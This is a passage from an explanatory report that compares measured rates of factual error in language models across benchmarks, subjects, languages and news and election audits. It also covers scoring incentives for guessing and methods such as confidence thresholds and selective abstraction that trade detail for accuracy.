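The difference is larger for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% at high effort. The same October results gave 4% for Argon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) also reports a higher rate for Carbon than for Argon. A model that answers more questions correctly can have a higher rate without giving more wrong answers, so Carbon's rise does not show that extra effort made it less reliable overall.

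### Why the 2025 and 2026 scores are not a trend

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The highest was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. The table gives the results for four models, all of them now superseded. (The net scores for the last three follow from the other two columns.)

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
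|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | About 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | About −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but still had a higher net score because it guessed much less often. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Anthropic also led in June 2026, but The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5's record score came mainly from higher accuracy, while its hallucination rate was in the middle of the field. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, attributed part of the Google model's gains on the Intelligence Index to lower hallucination.

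The best net scores, 4.8 and then 67 a year later, can't be compared directly because they come from different sets of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions, which had become too easy to separate the models, and 600 questions that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models scored lower on the new version, although the models had not changed.

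Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10. Its accuracy is 70%, its net score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 67%. If the tester removes 30 questions that the model answered correctly, its accuracy falls to 57% and its net score to 29. The hallucination rate stays at 67% because its calculation excludes correct answers. The new and corrected questions could still raise or lower it.

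Models have clearly gained knowledge since 2025, because the leading models now score far higher even though the test has lost many of its easy questions. The size of the gain is unknown without results for the same models on both versions of the test.

The grading changed even within the original version. Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model twice, most recently in August 2026, when it reported a slight increase in scores across the affected tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5 had a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55% at its June launch. In September, Artificial Analysis gave its hallucination rate as 63.6%, and its accuracy of 65.4% implies a net score of about 43. Both measures can rise together only if accuracy rises too, and accuracy was about 61% in June. The new grader may have accepted as correct some answers that the old one marked as partial. That would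 shrink the denominator of the hallucination rate and raise the rate by several points without any change in the model.

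## How factual error rates differ by subject, language and product

To compare a model's error rates in law and medicine, a tester has to use the same method for both. Even then, one rate may be higher only because the questions were harder. Comparisons between languages and between products have the same problem.

### Law, research, medicine and programming

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions in four subjects: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answered, a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim.

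A judge program takes up to five claims from each answer, searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist, a detail of the citation is wrong, or the source does not fully support the claim. For example, one claim was that SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper is real, but SimpleQA was designed to include only questions whose answers should not change over time.

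This definition is broader than factual error. A true statement fails if it goes slightly beyond its source or if its citation has the wrong year.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead checks for packages, functions and settings that do not exist. An answer containing even one of these counts as a hallucination.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
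|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, a small model | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |

The first three columns show shares of claims and the last shows a share of answers, so the programming rates are not comparable with the others. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

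Without web search, every model in the table did much worse on medicine than on law. This doesn't mean that they knew less medicine, because the medical questions come from particular guideline documents. One legal question, by contrast, is whether a witness may repeat what a defendant said the night before a crime, which depends on rules that any textbook on evidence covers. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. As with AA-Omniscience, the questions are harder than most that people ask a chatbot.

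A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that obscurity matters more than subject. They asked models 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science, and the subject seemed to make little difference. Models often guessed when asked about a real but little-known artwork or paper, and were more likely to abstain when it was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that little-known items, unlike invented ones, leave some traces in the training text, which make models more likely to guess.

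Web search helped the models find real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On the research questions, web search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty citation from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, faulty citations fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited encyclopedia-style pages more often, which probably explains its lower rate of unsupported claims with web search.

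With search, GPT-5.2's error rate rose by about two percentage points in law and Claude's rose by about three in programming, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next, partly because models reused their own false references. On the research questions, DeepSeek-Reasoner later repeated the smallest share of the false references in its first answers, 3.7% (16 of 433), and GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the largest, 20.5% (34 of 166). In programming, the rate fell over the conversation because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

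Error rates can depend far more on the questions and how answers are checked than on the subject. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, the question set published with SAFE, even without web search. On HalluHard's medical questions, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 83.8%. LongFact covers well-documented topics, and a claim can pass without an exact citation.

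Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from a 2024 study of commercial research tools for lawyers. That study found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search had similar rates in HalluHard (33.0% and 35.6%), but those are shares of claims, and the shares of answers would probably be higher.

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Such incidents can't be used to estimate how often models invent cases, because nobody counts the filings in which a model's citations were correct.

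### Invented software packages

Programmers often install ready-made code, called packages, by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it for people to install.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated an earlier study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov ran the same 39,969 prompts, split between Python and JavaScript, on five models in April 2026 and checked the package names they produced against the live registries in November. A name counted as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it.

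| Model | Invented, per package mentioned | Answers with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package and the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. About 3.1% of its remaining answers contained an invented package.

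The best 2026 result is no better than the rate of 3.59% per package for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study. One reason is that the earlier study tested 16 models, while the new one tested only five, which were not the strongest available. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model that ran with minimal reasoning, and neither Claude model used extended thinking. The weaker end of the range improved much more. Open models averaged 21.7% in the earlier study, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study, had a rate of 4.80%.

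The checking method also changed. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% for the same five models. The largest correction was for import names that differ from package names. Python programmers install "scikit-learn", for example, but write "sklearn" in their code, so a correct line of code can look like a reference to a missing package. If this error was equally common in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo's true rate would be nearer 3%, and the 2026 models would look slightly worse by comparison.

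The mistake may also be hard to remove with more training on similar text. Whether somebody has registered a plausible name is an arbitrary fact, and tutorials often refer to packages informally. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, more than half of them one character away from a real package. This suggests that the models learned the same misleading patterns from similar sources. Churilov also suggests that developers may gain little more from cleaning up their training data, but did not test this. The models could not look names up, and Churilov notes that retrieval could eliminate the problem.

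The type of prompt also affects the rate. Across the five models, the rates were 2.28% and 3.10% on two sets of real questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and 4.79% and 5.44% on two sets written by a model. In HalluHard, between 16% and 75% of programming answers contained an invention, depending on the model. That test also counts functions and settings that do not exist, which were more common than invented packages. Some of its questions encourage guessing, such as a request for five Scala libraries that do the same specialised job.

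Attackers do not yet seem to be using most of the invented package names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov collected had been registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

### English and other languages

Models are usually trained on far more text in English than in other languages, so they may make more factual errors in those other languages. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 facts from Wikidata. GPT-4o was wrong on 22.4% of questions in English, 35.7% in a middle tier of languages and 44.1% in the tier with the fewest resources. Qwen-2.5-72B was wrong on 27.8%, 39.2% and 48.3%, respectively. Both models declined to answer less than 3% of the time.

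In English, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of questions about dates and times but 12.8% of those about geography, a gap nearly as large as the one between English and the lowest language tier. Shen and colleagues sampled facts by language tier, so some of the difference between tiers may come from differences in the facts sampled. Both models also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

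Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, report even higher rates in Arabic, but they chose questions that models tend to get wrong. They started with 1,500 questions, removed the unsuitable ones, and tried the remaining 1,153 on 17 models. They kept the 327 questions on which at least three models hallucinated, then added 500 new ones aimed at the weaknesses they had found. One question asks when Saudi Arabia became independent from colonial rule, although it was never a colony.

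People graded the answers to the final 827 questions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the lowest overall rate of factual hallucination, at 25.15%, though its rate on questions about Arab culture was 33.44%. Noon, a model built for Arabic, had the highest overall rate, at 85.01%. The other three Arabic models had rates between 68.68% and 80.41%. All four are small (about 7 to 9 billion parameters), so their results do not show that specialising in Arabic makes a model less accurate.

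HalluScore is useful for finding models' weaknesses in Arabic, but it cannot show how much the language itself contributes to them, because that would require asking the same questions in another language. Its results also leave out the questions discarded from the original pool. At most two of the 17 models hallucinated on each of those questions, so the average rate on them was below 12%.

A more direct comparison comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models the same 150 questions about voting in ten US states, in both English and Spanish. The models could search the web.

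| Grade | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct but incomplete or unclear | 16% | About 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 89% to 82% for GPT-5.5 and from 61% to 38% for Meta's Muse Spark. Roughly two-thirds of the overall drop came from incomplete answers, even though the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. Some left out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. Others used literal translations that confused polling places with county election offices.

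The gap nearly disappeared when the audit tested false claims about past elections. Across another 600 answers, the models refuted the claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. These claims had received wide press coverage and fact-checking, so the models probably had more source material. An answer is also easier to check when it only has to reject a claim, while a complete answer about voting has to include every step that, if missed, could stop someone's vote from counting.

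### News and public information

A product's error rate depends on its search tool and settings as well as on the model. It also changes without any announcement that a user would notice. Auditors therefore test the product's answers, often on questions whose correct answers have recently changed.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on ten weeks of such tests by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that put the same questions to leading models every day. For the first report, its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the facts were right, sources and uncertainty were clear, the information was current, the answers stayed consistent, and answers on civic questions were balanced and helped people take part.

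The daily repetition matters because a single test can't distinguish a lasting error from an occasional one. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, and warn against treating small differences between models as stable.

Full Fact found many reliable answers, along with outdated ones and some that changed from day to day. Several models gave one general answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, if someone in Cardiff asked whether prescriptions are free and a chatbot replied that patients in the UK have to pay, that would be a factual error, because patients pay in England but not in Wales. "It depends on where you live" would be true but vague if the chatbot knew that the person was in Cardiff.

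None of the models repeated the central false claim in Full Fact's more sensitive civic questions. But in a separate test in August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, some even after Full Fact had published articles on them. The two results are compatible because a new fake has had far less coverage than a long-running political dispute.

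News audits have produced higher headline figures. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of AI assistants that involved 22 media organisations. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the study found these problems:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
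| A problem with sources | 31% |
| A major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The 45% figure includes faults other than factual errors, such as crediting information to the wrong news outlet. Google's Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The 20% figure is closer to a factual error rate, but it covers only major problems.

Results also differed between the organisations that took part. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that, in the German broadcaster's own results, 53% of answers had notable flaws and 29% had problems with factual accuracy. Some answers named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz replaced him. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later one.

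*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 factual questions based on same-day reporting from six BBC regional services, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The best systems chose the right answer from a list more than 90% of the time, even for events reported a few hours earlier. Their accuracy dropped by 11% to 13% when they had to write the answer themselves, which would leave it at roughly 80%.

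The lower figure is the better guide because it comes from written answers, which are closer to ordinary use. But it measures only whether the chatbot got one fact right. The European study graded whole answers, which could also fail because a second fact was wrong, a source was missing or an opinion was presented as fact.

### Two election audits, 0% and 12%

Several groups have audited language models' answers about elections. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* reports that experts rated 51% of answers from five models as inaccurate in January 2024, and 52% in a repeat test that March. Llama 2 twice described a service for voting by text message, which does not exist anywhere in the United States.

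*AI and Elections* (2026), by the pro-democracy group States United, describes two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. But a few months later, de la Fuente and colleagues graded 12% of the English answers in their study as outdated or inaccurate.

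| | States United, second round | De la Fuente and colleagues, English |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January and February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Products | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | Six models, five of them through developer interfaces |
| States | Three | Ten, chosen partly for recent changes and disputes |
| Questions | Common matters such as registration, dates and candidates | 15 per state, including eight about its own rules |
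| What counts as an error | A claim that official sources show to be false | A false claim, an outdated rule or a conditional outcome stated as certain |
| Answers with an error | 0% of 402 | 12% of 900 |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. When a rule has changed, almost every model can give the old version. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the 2026 election to resolve this, but all the models except Gemini gave an older deadline of five business days. In Minnesota, models often said that the witness to an absentee ballot had to be a registered voter there or a notary, although the state dropped that rule in 2024.

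Four of the 150 questions, all of this kind, produced about a tenth of all the outdated or inaccurate answers in the two languages. Rates also differed by state. In English, 7% of answers about Georgia were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% of answers about Ohio.

Asking a model directly about a rule can hide a gap in its knowledge that broader questions reveal. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on their postal ballot, but officials can verify a ballot without them by checking the signature. Of 12 answers to a question about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Across three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and just 4 of those explained that the signature could be used instead.

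The 12% is an average across six models, and some did much better than others. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, so at most 11% of its answers had any fault, including omissions, compared with an average of 29% for all six models. The developer interfaces may also behave differently from the apps that voters use.

The fall from about 7% or 8% to 0% is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two rounds differed. During the second round, Google began to replace its written summaries with lists of links for election questions. At least 79 of the 402 answers, about a fifth, were such lists, which made no statements about voting and so could not contain false ones. The first round also covered six states, while the second covered only three.

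Grading rules matter most for answers that are true but incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. States United recorded these answers as incomplete, not inaccurate, because the candidates ChatGPT named were real. De la Fuente and colleagues also separated omissions from errors, but their headline figure of 29% includes omissions. Counting only false claims would make both sets of answers look much better.

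A third audit, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, has the most alarming headline figure, a 90% chance that an election answer is materially flawed. That figure combines factual errors with partisan slant and citations of outlets controlled by foreign states. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error, rising to nearly 52% for Grok. The 36% is the figure to compare with the 12% from June, although NewsBench tests news and current events, so its election questions probably go well beyond how to cast a vote.

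## The trade-off between detail and accuracy

Without learning anything new, a model can lower its rate of false statements by giving less detail, but its answers may then be less useful.

### A date, a year and a decade

Suppose the couple in Lisbon ask when the great earthquake struck. The model gives a 60% chance to 1 November 1755, 25% to other days in 1755, 10% to other years in the 1750s and 5% to all other decades. (These figures are invented.)

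| Answer | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| "1 November 1755" | 60% |
| "1755" | 85% |
| "The 1750s" | 95% |

If the earthquake struck on 1 November 1755, it also struck in 1755 and in the 1750s. The general answers are true whenever the exact date is, and they may be true in other cases too. For any claim A that implies a more general claim B,

P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) ≥ P(A)

The rule that a vaguer answer is at least as likely to be true as a more detailed one holds only if the detailed answer implies the vaguer one. "The early 1700s" covers far more days than "1 November 1755", but it does not include that date, and in this example it is much less likely to be true.

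A reply can also become more detailed by adding claims, and each added claim could be wrong. Similarly, the plan "see the museum on Saturday" can meet its constraints in more ways than "see the museum at 10:00 on Saturday", but whoever follows it has to find a suitable time themselves.

### The argument that tests reward guessing

An influential explanation of why models guess comes from a 2025 paper by OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, present a revised version by the same four researchers. The argument runs as follows:

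1. A model that learns to predict text will make false statements about some facts, even if its training text contains no errors.
2. Later training could prevent many of these statements by teaching the model to abstain when it is unsure.
3. Most influential tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention.
4. Under this scoring, a guess has a better expected score than an abstention.
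5. Developers choose and train models partly by their test scores, so the models keep guessing.

The fourth step is simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is correct and L the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). The table also shows this score for the exact date of the earthquake, which has a 60% chance of being correct.

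| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 (as in AA-Omniscience's net score) | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.)

Grading that requires an exact answer discourages general ones. If the answer key accepts only the full date, "1755" gets no marks, even though it is more likely to be true. Giving every true answer full marks would instead discourage detail, because "the 1750s" would be the best reply even for a model that could almost certainly give the right day.

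### Objections and later evidence

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of labelling statements as valid or not. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are hard to label because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

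The proof covers models after they have learned to predict text and before any further training. It also explains some mistakes less well than others, such as invented references to books and papers, which are common even though real titles tend to appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store lists of titles.

Abstaining is possible in principle. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. But that program can check its list, whereas a language model has to estimate what it knows. Fan and colleagues found that models guessed more about obscure real artworks than about invented ones, which suggests that these estimates are often poor.

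The evidence that tests discourage language models from abstaining is strong but dated. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could still give an abstention fewer points than an answer with factual errors. AA-Omniscience, released later that year, penalizes wrong answers, but it is only one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

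To show how accuracy scores could influence developers, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model answered each question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

| Model | Correct | Correct, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
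| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.)

The check removed more wrong answers than correct ones for every model, but models using it would score lower in a ranking by accuracy. This does not show that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason.

Public tests can't fully explain why models guess, because developers face the same tests and their models guess at very different rates. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2.

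How answers are scored during training may matter more. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding only correct answers doesn't penalize guesses and often makes models' confidence less accurate. It proposes having the model state its confidence and adding a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between that confidence and the result. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence then loses 0.81 points, while one given with 50% confidence loses 0.25. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that models are also pushed towards inventing detail if the programs that score their answers during training give higher scores to confident, wordy ones.

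### Telling a model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain. Their results for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA show that an instruction about scoring can greatly change how often a model guesses. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the model answered 16.0% of questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered 21.8% correctly, got 76.7% wrong and left 1.5% unanswered.

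Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct. Giving them still raises the score if there is no penalty for errors, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would lower the score from −4.8 to −54.9 per 100 questions.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with stated penalties for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

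Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. They calculated how each model would have scored if a program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this would have improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten scores would still have been below zero, the score for abstaining every time, so poor confidence estimates were also part of the problem at these penalties. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence, for example, averaged 91% on these questions and was typically about 84 percentage points too high.

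The two studies differ less than they seem to. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' main experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a closer link between confidence and abstention in Gemma 27B, an open model. Without a set threshold, Gemma was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. When given a threshold, it was moderately too cautious because it gave its confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold.

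Training may solve this more reliably than prompting. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first single model successfully trained to follow different accuracy targets in the prompt, such as answering only when it can keep at least 90% of its answers correct. Models from earlier attempts treated all the targets alike.

### Retreating to a general claim

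A model that lacks a specific fact can make a more general claim instead of guessing or abstaining, in line with Grice's maxims. But the Pythia models in Srinivas and colleagues' August 2026 experiment overwhelmingly favoured specific completions for invented names, even though their activations carried information about which names were familiar.

In samples from the training text, real names typically appeared hundreds of times and invented ones at most twice. A second classifier could also predict from the activations just before the completion whether the model would give a specific or a general answer.

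Srinivas and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to ready-made completions, to check whether an unlucky first word had forced the models into specific completions. The larger models assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific completion than to correct general ones such as "his hometown", while the smallest models did the opposite. Longer descriptions of the person made specific completions more probable relative to general ones.

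A judge model labelled the completions that the models wrote themselves. Its labels matched those of human annotators 90.8% of the time overall, but differed on about one specificity label in eight, so the exact counts are uncertain. The comparison of ready-made completions did not depend on the judge.

The preference is hard to interpret because Pythia only predicts text, and writers who begin "he was born in" nearly always go on to name a place. Even a perfect predictor of text would therefore give "his hometown" a low probability. The general answers that are certain to be correct for an invented person contain almost no information, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would give a less specific but still useful answer, such as "Australia".

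The result does not carry over directly to current products, which have had much more training. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of questions unanswered, which shows that further training can teach a model to abstain. Teaching a model to make a more general claim instead seems to be harder. When Goren and colleagues told five newer models to match their level of detail to their certainty, the answers contained more unsupported claims than the researchers' own method produced for the same amount of information. The average difference was 12 percentage points on biographies. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models, so it is unknown whether current products also have an unused internal signal of unfamiliarity.

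### Selective abstraction

Goren and colleagues' method, selective abstraction, edits an answer after the model has written it. For example, it could edit the earlier claim that wrongly dates the earthquake that damaged the Carmo convent to 1775.

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. It scores its confidence in each claim.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and scores those too.
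5. A simple rule keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if no version qualifies.
6. The model rebuilds the text from the remaining claims.

The table shows what step 4 might produce, with invented scores.

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The earthquake struck in 1775 | 55% |
| The earthquake struck in the second half of the eighteenth century | 85% |
| The earthquake struck in the eighteenth century | 95% |

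With a threshold of 80%, the new text would place the earthquake in the second half of the century, and with 90% it would give only the century. Both statements are true, although the model never identified the correct year.

Goren and colleagues judge the result by two quantities:

risk = unsupported claims / all claims in the revised answer

coverage = information in the revised answer / information in the original answer

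As in FActScore, a true claim still counts as unsupported if Wikipedia has no evidence for it. Coverage uses the information measure described earlier, so replacing "born in London" (0.39) with "born in England" (0.28) keeps about 72% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. The table shows this for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on ten biographies.

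| Version | Coverage | Risk | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 100% | 80.9% | 109 seconds |
| Threshold of 20% | 92.3% | 76.0% | 281 seconds |
| Threshold of 50% | 83.6% | 70.9% | 281 seconds |
| Threshold of 80% | 75.8% | 64.2% | 281 seconds |

At a threshold of 80%, almost two-thirds of the claims still lacked support, though a user might expect at most a fifth to fail, because the model's confidence was far too high. Goren and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the threshold by trying the method on answers that a fact-checker has already labelled. In their tests, this brought the average risk close to the target. The method takes more than twice as long as writing the original answer, but letting the model reason for longer took 231 seconds and barely reduced the risk, to 79.3%.

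Goren and colleagues compared methods across all thresholds by plotting risk against coverage and measuring the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. The table compares selective abstraction with deleting doubtful claims, on the biographies from FActScore and the broader questions from LongFact. All areas are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Biographies: deletion | Biographies: abstraction | LongFact: deletion | LongFact: abstraction |
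|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 13.99 | 12.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 36.42 | 28.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 32.38 | 27.86 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 | 40.31 | 15.79 | 14.02 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 | 41.09 | 30.27 | 27.26 |

Selective abstraction did better in every case. The largest relative reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where the area fell from 11.64 to 7.49. Each comparison includes only the range of coverage that both methods reached, so the areas are not error rates.

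Most of the benefit comes from rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them. Goren and colleagues also tested letting the models rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a series of less specific versions. Compared with free rewriting, selective abstraction reduced the area by a further 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, on average, although free rewriting was very slightly better for gpt-oss-120b on biographies.

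### Are the revised answers more useful?

Readers may care about the details that the method removes, so Goren and colleagues compared 100 original answers with their revised versions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without being told which version was which, and chose the one that would be more useful to the person asking.

| Model that wrote the answers | Revised preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
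|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

One person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority verdict on 25 of them. This is limited human evidence for the result.

GPT-5.2 had the largest relative improvement in the area under the curve, yet the judge usually preferred its original answers, probably because they contained few errors. On biographies, the method reduced GPT-5.2's area by about 4 points and gpt-oss-120b's by about 16. In many pairs where GPT-5.2's original won, both versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. The revised version won when it removed an important error and still answered the question.

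With only 20 pairs for GPT-5.2, the size of the preference is uncertain, but a split as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the pattern holds, the method will help less as models become more accurate, unless it can identify their remaining errors more precisely.

### Training a model to adjust its level of detail

Editing every answer is slow, so other researchers have tried to train models to choose how much detail to give. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user request a level of accuracy, such as 90% of the facts in a biography being correct. To create training examples, they deleted the facts a model was least confident about from its biographies until the rest met the target.

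Before training, Mistral-7B, a small and old open model, met a request for 90% accuracy in 3.8% of its biographies, which was no better than without the request. After training, it did so in 12.6%. For requests for 100% accuracy, the success rate rose from 0% to 23.6%. The higher rate for the stricter request is odd, because any biography that meets the 100% target also meets the 90% one. The stricter request may have led to much shorter biographies. Even after training, more than three-quarters of the biographies written for the 100% target contained at least one unsupported fact.

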